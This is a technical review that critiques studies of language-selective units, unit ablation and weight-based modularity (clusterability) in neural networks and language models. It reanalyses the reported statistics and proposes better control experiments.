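The resemblance to the brain also depends on how many units one compares. AlKhamissi and colleagues used units from the models to predict recorded activity in the human language network. Very small sets of selected units predicted this activity better than random sets of the same size. But with 1% of units, the size of the proposed language network, the difference was not significant in either of two datasets (p = 0.08 and 0.46).

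### The ablation results

To test importance, the team set the selected units to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured performance on three benchmarks: SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and GLUE, which tests broader language understanding. For comparison, they ablated three random sets of the same size in each model, drawn from the remaining units. The intact models scored 73.3% on average across the benchmarks. Averaging the results for the ten models gives these losses:

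| Share of units ablated | Loss from selected units (points) | Loss from random units (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 |

At 0.125%, the paper reports an effect size (Cohen's d, a difference in averages divided by the spread) of 0.8 for the selected units and 0.1 for random ones. At 1%, four models scored between 49% and 54% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%.

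Individual models vary widely around these averages. In Gemma-2B, removing 46 units (0.125% of the total) lowered the average score from 69.7% to 45.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 163 units lowered it only from 77.1% to 75.4%. The random sets also came from the whole model, while the selected units cluster in certain layers, so the comparison does not control for layer.

### What the p-values count

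The paper reports extremely small p-values for these ablations, such as p < 5⁻⁴³ (probably meaning 5 × 10⁻⁴³) at 0.125%. It does not state which test was used or what counted as an observation. With an effect size of 0.8, a paired t-test would need about 380 observations to reach that value, so the test cannot have used one result per model. The three benchmarks have 105 subtasks in total, so ten models would provide 1,050 subtask scores, more than enough.

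Subtask scores from one model, like results from different prompts given to a single training run, are not independent evidence for a claim about language models in general, so each model should count as one observation.

The published results are detailed enough to redo the calculation this way. In all ten models, ablating 0.125% of units did more damage when the localiser had chosen them. The difference in damage ranged from 1.5 to 24.1 points, with an average of 12.1 and a standard deviation of 9.0. A t-test gives

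t = 12.1 / (9.0/√10) ≈ 4.3,

and a p-value of about 0.002. A test that randomly reverses the sign of each difference gives the same answer, because the chance that all ten point the same way is 2/2¹⁰. Some of the models are close relatives, such as two versions of GPT-2. Averaging within each of the six families leaves six positive differences and a p-value of 2/2⁶, or 0.03.

The selected units therefore seem to matter more than random ones, though the evidence is far weaker than the reported figures suggest. Even a tiny p-value here would show only that these units matter more, not that they are specialised for language.

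### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for equivalents of two other brain networks. One, the multiple demand network, becomes more active when a task is harder. To find it, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. They then ablated the top 1% of units and tested ten models on multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If these units handle demanding problems, their removal should do more harm as the questions get harder. The team reports this pattern in three models, but the detailed results do not clearly support it:

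| Model | Loss at level 1 (points) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 14.0 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 4.4 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | −2.8 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

Phi-3.5 lost less accuracy as the questions got harder, and Gemma's loss showed no trend. LLaMA-2's accuracy rose at the easiest level, but the intact model scored only 29.4% overall, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At the hardest level, all three models lost more accuracy from removing the selected units than from removing random ones. This was not true of some other models. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, fell from 48.8% to 39.8% without the selected units and to 39.4% without random ones.

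The other network supports theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe or want. The localiser compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. With so few stories, the top 1% of units could reach an average d′ of about 1.2 by chance, even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story. The team found signs of specialised units in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 81% to 65%, while removing random units lowered it to 77%. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%.

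The paper gives significant p-values for the three models in the mathematics test and the four in the theory-of-mind test. These appear to cover only the models that showed the effect, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A fair test would include all ten models or look for the effect in new ones.

### The outlier objection

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation of the language results. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Even storing these activations less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser tends to select these outliers, setting them to zero could disable the model even if they have nothing to do with language.

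A large activation does not by itself produce a large t-statistic. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their spread by 20, so the result is unchanged. But the localiser compares the size of activations and ignores their sign, and this can favour units that are far from zero. Suppose two units each have a standard deviation of 1 within each condition:

| | Average on sentences | Average on non-words | d′ with signs | d′ without signs |
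|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unit | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Outlier unit | 21 | 19 | 2 | 2 |

The two units distinguish sentences from non-words equally well, but the localiser can detect only the outlier. Setting each unit to zero also moves the outlier about 20 standard deviations from its usual activation, but moves the ordinary unit only one.

Hanna and colleagues did not check how many of the selected units are outliers, so their explanation remains possible. Gemma-2B collapsed after losing 46 units, as one would expect if a few of them were outliers, but losing a small and important language network could have the same effect. Activity-matched control sets would help separate these explanations, as would repeating the ablation with the outliers left intact.

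A second weakness, even if none of the units is an outlier, is that AlKhamissi and colleagues did not check whether ablating the language units harmed language selectively. Hanna and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier study of a "core linguistic region". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and therefore cannot perform any task posed in words. When they asked the damaged models to continue "The quick brown fox", one repeated the word "fool" and others produced fragments and punctuation. A model that had lost all its abilities might respond in the same way. The case for a specialised language network in the human brain is much stronger, because some patients with severe language impairments can still do arithmetic.

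### Comparing circuits for different tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for a division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using circuits instead of selective units. They compared formal tasks, which depend on the rules and vocabulary of a language, with functional tasks, which use language to reason or recall facts. The five formal tasks included matching a verb to its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The five functional tasks included keeping track of objects in boxes and naming the capital of a country.

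To find each circuit, they used pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They then estimated how much the model's answer would change if one connection carried the signal from the other prompt:

estimated effect ≈ (z′ − z) · g.

Here z and z′ are the sending component's outputs for the two prompts, and g is the gradient of the task score with respect to the receiving component's input. They added the connections with the largest effects, positive or negative, until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

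The study compared circuits by overlap and cross-task performance. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task performance is how well one task's circuit performs another task. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does when given the altered prompt.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
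|---|---|---|
| Two different formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two different functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap results give little support to a single language network, because formal circuits share only slightly more connections with one another than with functional circuits. The overlaps depend partly on circuit size. The average circuit for matching verbs to subjects contains 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contains 3.00%, so their overlap would be only about 0.24 even if the smaller lay entirely inside the larger. But two random circuits with 2% of the connections each would overlap by about 0.01, so most of the observed overlaps are well above chance.

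The functional prompts also contain language, which might explain why their circuits overlap with formal ones. To check this, the team added two tasks without ordinary language: solving sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones. Much of what the circuits share is a set of connections between MLP blocks that runs through the whole model. Removing this set at least halved the size of each circuit but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

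Cross-task performance supports a division between the two kinds of task. Circuits performed other tasks of the same kind better than tasks of the other kind, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single units instead of connections. They consider this measure informative because a circuit gains more from including an important connection than a minor one. But even between formal tasks, median performance was only 0.11, far below the 0.85 that each circuit reaches on its own task. These results suggest that formal tasks use related mechanisms, but not that one circuit handles them all.

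The circuit study also tests a different claim from the one AlKhamissi and colleagues made. A unit could be active for every sentence and necessary for the model to produce language, yet respond identically to "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". In that case z′ − z = 0, so its estimated effect is zero. The method can therefore miss general language units that a contrast between sentences and non-words would find. The low overlap between formal circuits is evidence against a shared mechanism for the grammatical distinctions tested, but it doesn't rule out the kind of language network AlKhamissi and colleagues propose.

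### Units for grammatical agreement

A later paper, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), bears on the outlier objection. Tuckute worked on both this paper and the original study. The team used a similar localiser to find units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. When they ran the localiser separately on two halves of the pairs, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon.

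They then randomly split grammatical sentences into two groups and labelled one group ungrammatical. The overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly the level expected by chance. If the localiser selected outliers simply because they were outliers, it should have chosen many of the same units in both halves even with false labels, so the control rules out the simplest version of the objection. The selected units could still include outliers that do respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

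For the ablation test, the team chose units using half of the sentence pairs and measured accuracy on the other half. This avoids choosing and measuring on the same data. Across models and phenomena, the average losses were:

| Share of units set to zero | Loss from selected units (points) | Loss from random units (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
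| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Removing the selected units did more than five times as much damage as removing random ones at the 0.5% level, but only about 1.2 times as much at 5%. Removing 5% of units at random was already harmful, which left less room to detect any special role for the selected ones. A study that tested only the 5% level would have found little sign of specialisation, so researchers should report several levels or choose one in advance.

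The effect also varied widely between models. At the 1% level, the loss from selected units was 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral and 0.8 in DeepSeek. The average for the five models other than Gemma and Mistral was only 3.9 points.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the test with mean ablation and found losses of 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones. As they describe it, their method differs from ordinary mean ablation because they gave every ablated unit the same value, the average over all units in all layers. In most of the models, this average was almost zero, so the method would be nearly identical to setting units to zero. An outlier that is usually near 20, for example, would still move to about zero. The result therefore does little to answer the concern about setting units to zero in those models. Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would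 be a better test.

The results also count against a single set of units for all grammar. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, although one in Gemma was selected for 52. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and a plural noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement shared only 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena. But agreement also shared about 13% with units that responded to unsuitable nouns or verbs, so some of its units may respond to unexpected words in general. The study did not test whether removing agreement units spares other abilities.

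### A larger test of theory of mind

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) revisited theory of mind with 1,400 stimuli instead of the original 20 stories. They tested 20 models and eight versions of the localiser. They kept at most 1% of units, and only those that passed a corrected significance test, so the procedure could select fewer units or none. In ten-fold cross-validation, they selected units using 90% of the stimuli and tested them on the rest. For the simpler localisers, the selected units usually responded differently to the two conditions in the held-out stimuli too.

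The control sets contained the same number of units, but the team chose those that responded most similarly to the two conditions. They then compared accuracy on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which covers understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. The figures below are changes on the log-odds scale of their statistical model, with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that the model considers 95% likely to contain the true value:

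| Ability tested | Loss from selected units | Extra loss compared with control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

For a model that starts at 70% accuracy, a loss of 0.25 is about 5 or 6 percentage points, and an extra loss of 0.06 is a little more than 1 point. Removing the selected units does more damage than removing the controls, but most of that damage also occurs when the units removed do not distinguish the two kinds of story.

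The evidence that the effect is specific to social reasoning is weaker. The same ablation did not credibly reduce accuracy on two general language benchmarks, but the estimated effect was uncertain, at 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35). The difference between its effects on pragmatics and on general language was also uncertain, at 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41), so the results do not establish that the two effects differ, even though only the effect on pragmatics was credible.

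Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the ablation harmed object tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. A false-belief story requires the reader to remember where an object was and who saw it move. The selected units might therefore help a model follow any changing situation, even one that doesn't involve beliefs.

### Simulated aphasia

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to reproduce the effects of aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. They compared the picture-naming mistakes of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images and text, with those of 278 patients. They added random noise to the weights connected to a chosen share of units in one layer, rather than setting the units to zero. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and amount of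 noise, each with 50 random draws.

For 97.8% of patients, the best of 200,000 runs closely matched the patient's number of responses in at least six of seven categories, such as correct answers, related words and invented words. Taking the median result of the 50 draws at each patient's best setting, instead of the best single run, lowered the figure to 55.8%.

Choosing units with a localiser did not improve the match to patients. Yang and colleagues used the localiser to restrict the noise to units especially engaged in picture naming, and compared the results with those from units drawn at random from the whole layer. The share of well-matched patients was 1.08 percentage points lower with the localiser, which is within the normal variation between random draws.

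This suggests that reproducing patients' errors does not require damage to specialised units. The result is weaker evidence about whether such units exist, because the localiser used picture naming instead of the contrast between sentences and non-words. The search over thousands of settings could also hide a difference between the two sets of units, because more noise in one set might produce the same errors as less noise in the other. A test of specialisation would have to apply the same damage to both sets and also measure an ability that should survive.

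### An experiment that could decide the matter

AlKhamissi and colleagues say they cannot separate language from other abilities because language models receive only language as input. But Hanna and colleagues' sums and random-token task involve almost no language, so they make a double dissociation possible in principle, provided the intact model performs them well.

A researcher could select language units by contrasting sentences with non-words, and arithmetic units by contrasting hard and easy sums written in symbols. They would ablate each set by replacing every unit's activation with its own average, and test grammar, arithmetic and copying on new examples. The control sets would come from the same layers and match the selected units in usual activity and in how far the ablation moves them. The main explanations predict different results from ablating the language units:

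| Explanation | Grammar | Arithmetic and copying |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised language network | Falls much more than with matched controls | Change little |
| Outlier units | Falls about as much as with matched controls | Also fall |
| Important units that serve every task | Falls much more than with matched controls | Also fall much more than with matched controls |

A double dissociation also requires that removing the arithmetic units harm arithmetic more than grammar, and the result would need to hold in several families of models. If removing the language units impaired grammar but spared arithmetic and copying, and removing the arithmetic units had the opposite effect, the case for specialised language units would be much stronger than it is now. If removing the language units impaired all three abilities, it would be wrong to call them a "language network".

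## Is the wiring of a trained network more modular than chance?

Researchers can look for structural modules in a network's weights alone, whereas to look for a language network they had to feed text into a model and record or ablate its units. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked whether trained image networks divide into groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They did not address whether each group has its own function.

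### From a network to a score

Filan and colleagues first turn the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by links of different strengths. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), where every neuron in a layer can connect to every neuron in the next, the nodes are the neurons, input pixels and outputs. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight, so −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. A small grid of weights joins two channels, and the link's strength is the sum of the absolute values of those weights.

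They then divide the nodes into k clusters, X₁ to X_k, and score the division with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of every unit's link strengths in the cluster, so a link between two units in the cluster counts twice. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's volume that comes from links leaving it, and dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share. A low n-cut means the network divides well into clusters.

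Suppose a network has two input units, a and b, two output units, c and d, and four weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The best division into two clusters depends on where the strong weights are:

| Strong weights | Best division | Calculation | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–c and b–d (separate pairs) | {a, c} and {b, d} | 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 | 0.20 |
| a–c and a–d (shared unit) | {b} and {a, c, d} | 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8 | 1.05 |

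The links between clusters have a total strength of 0.2 in both cases. The scores differ because the second division cuts all of unit b's links. Without the volumes in the formula, splitting off one weakly connected unit would score as well as finding two real pairs.

Four units can form two clusters in only seven ways, but nobody could check every division of a network with more than a thousand neurons. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division without guaranteeing the best one:

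1. Put the link strengths in a matrix A, and the total strength of each unit's links on the diagonal of a second matrix D.
2. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every unit a number, and when the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected units get similar numbers.
4. Treat a unit's k numbers as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
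5. Group nearby units with k-means, which assigns each unit to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its units, and repeats until the groups settle.

In the network with separate pairs, the first eigenvector has the same value for all four units. The second is 1 for a and c and −1 for b and d, so k-means puts each pair in its own cluster.

### Why a raw score means little

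Random graphs can look very modular. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed this in 2004 for the modularity score Q, which Béna and Goodman used for their two-part network. An example in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* has 200 nodes, with the same 2% chance of a link between each pair. Dividing these nodes at random into seven equal modules would put about 8 links inside each module on average, but it is typically possible to find a division with about 36 in each.

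That graph has about 400 links, of which 7 × 36 = 252, or 63%, fall inside modules. A seventh of them, or 14%, would be expected to fall there by chance, so Q is about 0.63 − 0.14 = 0.49. Béna and Goodman's network reached a Q of 0.5 only when its two halves had no connections between them.

The modularity score Q subtracts the share of connections expected to fall within groups by chance, but that correction works only for a division chosen in advance. A clustering algorithm searches many possible divisions for the one with the best score, and some will score well by luck, just as some units look selective by luck on the data used to choose them.

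Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for the Q that such a search finds in a random graph with S nodes and link probability p:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/(pS))^(2/3).

The product pS is the average number of links per node, so sparse random graphs score higher than dense ones. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* extends this kind of estimate to graphs in which some nodes have many more links than others.

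The n-cut needs a similar comparison, because an uneven mixture of strong and weak weights can make a network easier to divide, regardless of where those weights are. The fairest comparison repeats the whole search on networks that lack the claimed structure.

### Three null distributions

Filan and colleagues used three kinds of comparison network:

| Comparison network | What stays the same | What a lower n-cut in the trained network suggests |
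|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised | The architecture | Training made the network easier to divide |
| All weights shuffled within each layer | Also each layer's set of weights, including the number of zeros | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Only non-zero weights shuffled within each layer | Also which units are connected | The placement of strong and weak connections matters |

"Clusterability in Neural Networks" calls a network *absolutely clusterable* to the extent that its n-cut is low, and *relatively clusterable* if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions. For convolutional networks, the paper shuffles the links between channels after building the graph.

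Shuffling the weights of the four-unit network can put its two strong weights in six pairs of positions. Two of these arrangements form separate pairs of units with an n-cut of 0.2, so a network with that score has an exact p-value of 2/6, or one third. Even the most modular arrangement can't reach significance in a network this small. Larger networks have far too many arrangements to list, so Filan and colleagues drew 50 shuffles for each. A network that is more modular than all 50 has a Monte Carlo p-value of 1/51, just under 0.02.

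None of the three comparisons preserves each neuron's total connection strength. If training gives some neurons strong connections and leaves others nearly unused, shuffling all the weights evens out these differences as well as breaking up any groups. A shuffle that kept each neuron's total strength would be a useful fourth comparison.

### Results by type of network

The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Small convolutional networks learned the same tasks, and versions of VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, learned CIFAR-10. For each setting, the team trained five networks on each dataset and measured them before and after pruning, which set the weakest weights to zero until only 10% of the weights were left.

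Some networks also had dropout or a penalty on their weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them towards zero, while an L2 penalty is proportional to their squares and mainly discourages large ones. The table gives the number of networks that beat all 50 of their shuffles:

| Training | MLPs, before / after pruning (of 10) | Small convolutional, before / after (of 10) | VGG, before / after (of 5) |
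|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10 / 10 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Dropout | 10 / 10 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 5 |
| L1 penalty | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| L2 penalty | 1 / 6 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Dropout and L2 | Not tested | Not tested | 1 / 4 |

If the weights were arranged at random, a network would be more clusterable than all its shuffled versions about 2% of the time. The MLPs trained with dropout or without regularisation are therefore more modular than chance. The results for convolutional networks are much less consistent. Pruning removed all signs of relative clusterability from the small convolutional networks, but VGGs trained with dropout showed it reliably only after pruning.

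The effects in MLPs are also modest in size. These are the average n-cuts for the networks trained on digits:

| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 0.14 |
| No regularisation, after pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 0.30 |
| Dropout, after pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 0.90 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the networks without regularisation by 1.14 and that of their shuffled versions by 0.98, so most of the apparent gain in modularity came from having fewer connections. Dropout tripled the difference in n-cut between the pruned networks and their shuffled versions. This is surprising because dropout encourages a neuron to rely on many others instead of a few that might be silent.

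These scores are for 12 clusters, so a division that ignored the wiring would have an n-cut of about 11. In the dropout networks, an average of 70% (8.35/12) of a cluster's connection strength still led out of it, compared with 77% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this study replaced, describes such networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

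The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. VGGs trained with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 4.70 after pruning. This makes them much more modular than randomly initialised VGGs, which had n-cuts of 8.45 to 8.63, but much less modular than networks with the same weights randomly shuffled, which averaged 0.74.

This is probably because an L1 penalty leaves a few strong weights among many weak ones. When the weights are shuffled, the strong ones tend to form small groups with almost no connection to the rest, like the separate pairs in the four-unit network. A trained network has to carry signals from input to output, so its strong weights need to share units. Filan and colleagues used a one-sided test, which treats a network that is less modular than its shuffles the same as one that resembles them.

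### Networks trained on ImageNet

For larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, the team used 100 shuffles each:

| Network | Trained n-cut | Shuffled mean ± standard deviation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9% |
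| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 1.1% |

The first five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than all but one. The p-values are nearly identical, but the effect sizes differ. ResNet-50's n-cut is only 1.4% lower than that of its shuffles, but this is a gap of about 60 standard deviations because the shuffles hardly vary. ResNet-18 shows the largest reduction, but it is only about two standard deviations.

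Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut by far, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches. Its shuffled versions keep those branches and score almost as low, so training contributed little of its modularity. Each network also had only one trained copy, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

### Does the structure come from learning?

Training could make weights more modular whether or not the network learns anything. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, their n-cuts were about the same as at initialisation. After pruning, the n-cuts averaged 9.34 without dropout, compared with 9.33 for their shuffles, and none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles.

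With only 3,000 random images and longer training, the networks without dropout memorised every label. All ten were more modular than their shuffled versions, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. This suggests that the structure develops when the network learns, even if the labels have no pattern.

The team also tested whether tasks with separable parts produce more modular networks. They placed two narrowed digits side by side in one image. In one task, the digits were the same and the network named that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen at random and the network gave the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately. After pruning, the difference from the shuffles was 0.72 for the addition task and 0.11 for the naming task. The gap between tasks was much smaller with clothing pictures, where the differences were 0.41 and 0.35 respectively.

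A network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines had an n-cut between those of networks trained on either alone. If modules developed to handle different kinds of input, its n-cut should have been lower than both.

The method can detect modules that researchers have planted. Before training some MLPs, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After the networks were trained on digits and pruned, their average n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions, with no loss of accuracy. The same approach had much less effect on convolutional networks. The MLP result shows that networks can be as accurate as the ordinary ones while having lower n-cuts.

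### Which connections survive pruning?

A network could beat ordinary shuffles because pruning left a modular pattern of connections, even if the strengths of those connections were arranged at random. Shuffling only the non-zero weights tests this. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports both comparisons for ten pruned MLPs per setting, using four clusters and 320 shuffles:

| Dataset and training | Beat every full shuffle | Beat every non-zero shuffle |
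|---|---|---|
| Digits, no dropout | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits, dropout | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Clothing, no dropout | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clothing, dropout | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, no dropout | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All ten networks trained on clothing without dropout passed the looser comparison, but none passed the stricter one. Their p-values on the stricter comparison ranged from 0.034 to 0.252. If the connection strengths were arranged at random, the chance of all ten p-values being 0.252 or lower would be less than one in 100,000. As a group, the networks are therefore more modular than their pattern of connections explains, but the evidence for any one of them is weak.

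Based on a few representative networks, Filan and colleagues say that their networks were "in all cases" more clusterable than expected from their pattern of connections. The full results support this for most networks trained on digits, but not for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were also less clusterable than all of their full shuffles.

The test may also have used fewer than 320 independent shuffles. Every p-value printed for these comparisons matches a count of shuffles plus one, divided by 321, and the count is always a multiple of ten (giving 11/321, 21/321 or 81/321, for example). That would be very unlikely with 320 independent shuffles, but it would happen if the program had produced 32 and counted each ten times. In that case, a network more modular than all 32 shuffles would have a p-value of 1/33, or 0.03, instead of 1/321.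 The agreement between networks would still be strong evidence, but the individual results would be much less certain.

### Discarded networks and the number of clusters

Some MLPs trained with an L2 penalty had an n-cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues found that small groups of neurons in these networks had become almost disconnected from the rest. If eleven of the twelve clusters are such groups and the twelfth contains everything else, hardly any connection strength crosses between clusters, so the score is nearly perfect even though the main part of the network remains undivided.

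The team retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. They had a sensible reason and reported the decision, but it meant that the measured outcome determined which networks they kept. Shuffled networks with very low scores still counted, as the average of 0.74 for one group of VGGs shows. The discarded MLPs would have looked exceptionally modular, so removing them probably did not inflate the main finding. Their removal did not affect networks trained without an L2 penalty, but it makes the L2 results for MLPs hard to interpret. A better procedure would be to measure only the main connected part of every network, trained or shuffled, and report the results with and without this restriction.

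The number of clusters matters less, as long as there are more than two. Most pruned MLPs trained on digits or clothing were more modular than all their shuffled versions when divided into four, seven or ten clusters, but none of the 40 were when divided into two. Filan and colleagues conclude only that their findings hold when the number of clusters is not too small.

The layers of the network offer a likely explanation. These MLPs have 200,704 possible weights between the 784 pixels and the first hidden layer, 65,536 between each pair of hidden layers and 2,560 before the output. Suppose that average connection strength is the same throughout. Cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers then gives an n-cut of

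65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 ≈ 0.34.

The trained networks scored between 0.31 and 0.33, so two-way clustering probably separated early layers from late ones. Shuffling weights within a layer cannot change the score of that division, so the test could not have detected modules that run through the layers.

In the 2020 paper, CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout showed the opposite pattern. Nine of ten were significantly clusterable when divided into two clusters, but only one was when divided into four. A researcher who chose the number of clusters after seeing the results could have reported either that most of these networks were significantly clusterable or that most were not.

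### Transformers

All of these networks classify images. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder to test because many of their components are not directly connected. Each attention head adds its output to a list of running totals, called the residual stream, which later components read. Researchers must therefore decide how to measure a link between two heads before they can test for modularity.

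Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the directions in which one head writes match those from which a later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

W is the writing head's matrix, R is the reading head's matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If one head's directions were rotated at random, C² would average 1/d, where d is the length of the list (768 in GPT-2 small). For one of the three ways a head can read, 89% of head pairs in trained GPT-2 small were more than two standard deviations from this value, compared with about 4% in a randomly initialised copy.

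These nulls show that training shapes the links between individual heads, but not that the heads form modules. To look for modules, Wang kept the links that were unusually strong for their kind and distance. Wang then divided the resulting graph with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to increase Q. It found five communities, with a Q of 0.283. Repeating the search from ten starting points gave Q values from 0.264 to 0.285.

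A random graph would score about the same. The graph that Wang divided has 133 heads and 717 links, or 10.8 links per head, and the formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives

(1 − 2/√133) × (2/10.8)^(2/3) ≈ 0.27.

This is only a rough comparison, because the formula treats all links as equally strong and allows any two heads to connect. Even so, a Q of 0.283 is little evidence of modular wiring. One community does appear to contain heads that matter for copying repeated text, which can happen even if the graph as a whole is no more modular than chance. Ablating its 30 heads removed 94.7% of the model's gain from copying repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random heads from the same layers.

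*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that positive modularity develops during training in the weights of a new type of language model. Random graphs also have positive modularity, so a positive score alone is weak evidence that the wiring is more modular than chance. One graph in the paper has 8,192 neurons and 46,820 connections, and a random graph of that size has a modularity of about 0.3 by the same formula.

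Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, linked neurons whose activations rise and fall together and tested whether the neurons that matter most for predicting rare words form clusters. In GPT-2 XL, the modularity of these neurons was 0.07 to 0.11, compared with 0.09 for random groups of the same size, and no difference was significant. This counts against tight clusters among those neurons, but it does not test the wiring, because neurons can be active together without having strong connections. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also judges groups by function rather than wiring, testing whether they are necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour.

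The nulls in Wang's and Liu's studies are therefore not comparable with Filan and colleagues' shuffled weights. A closer equivalent for the graph of GPT-2's heads would be to shuffle the links among pairs of heads the same number of layers apart. The Louvain algorithm could then be run on each shuffled graph to see where 0.283 ranks among the results. With only 144 heads, a thousand shuffles would take little computing time.

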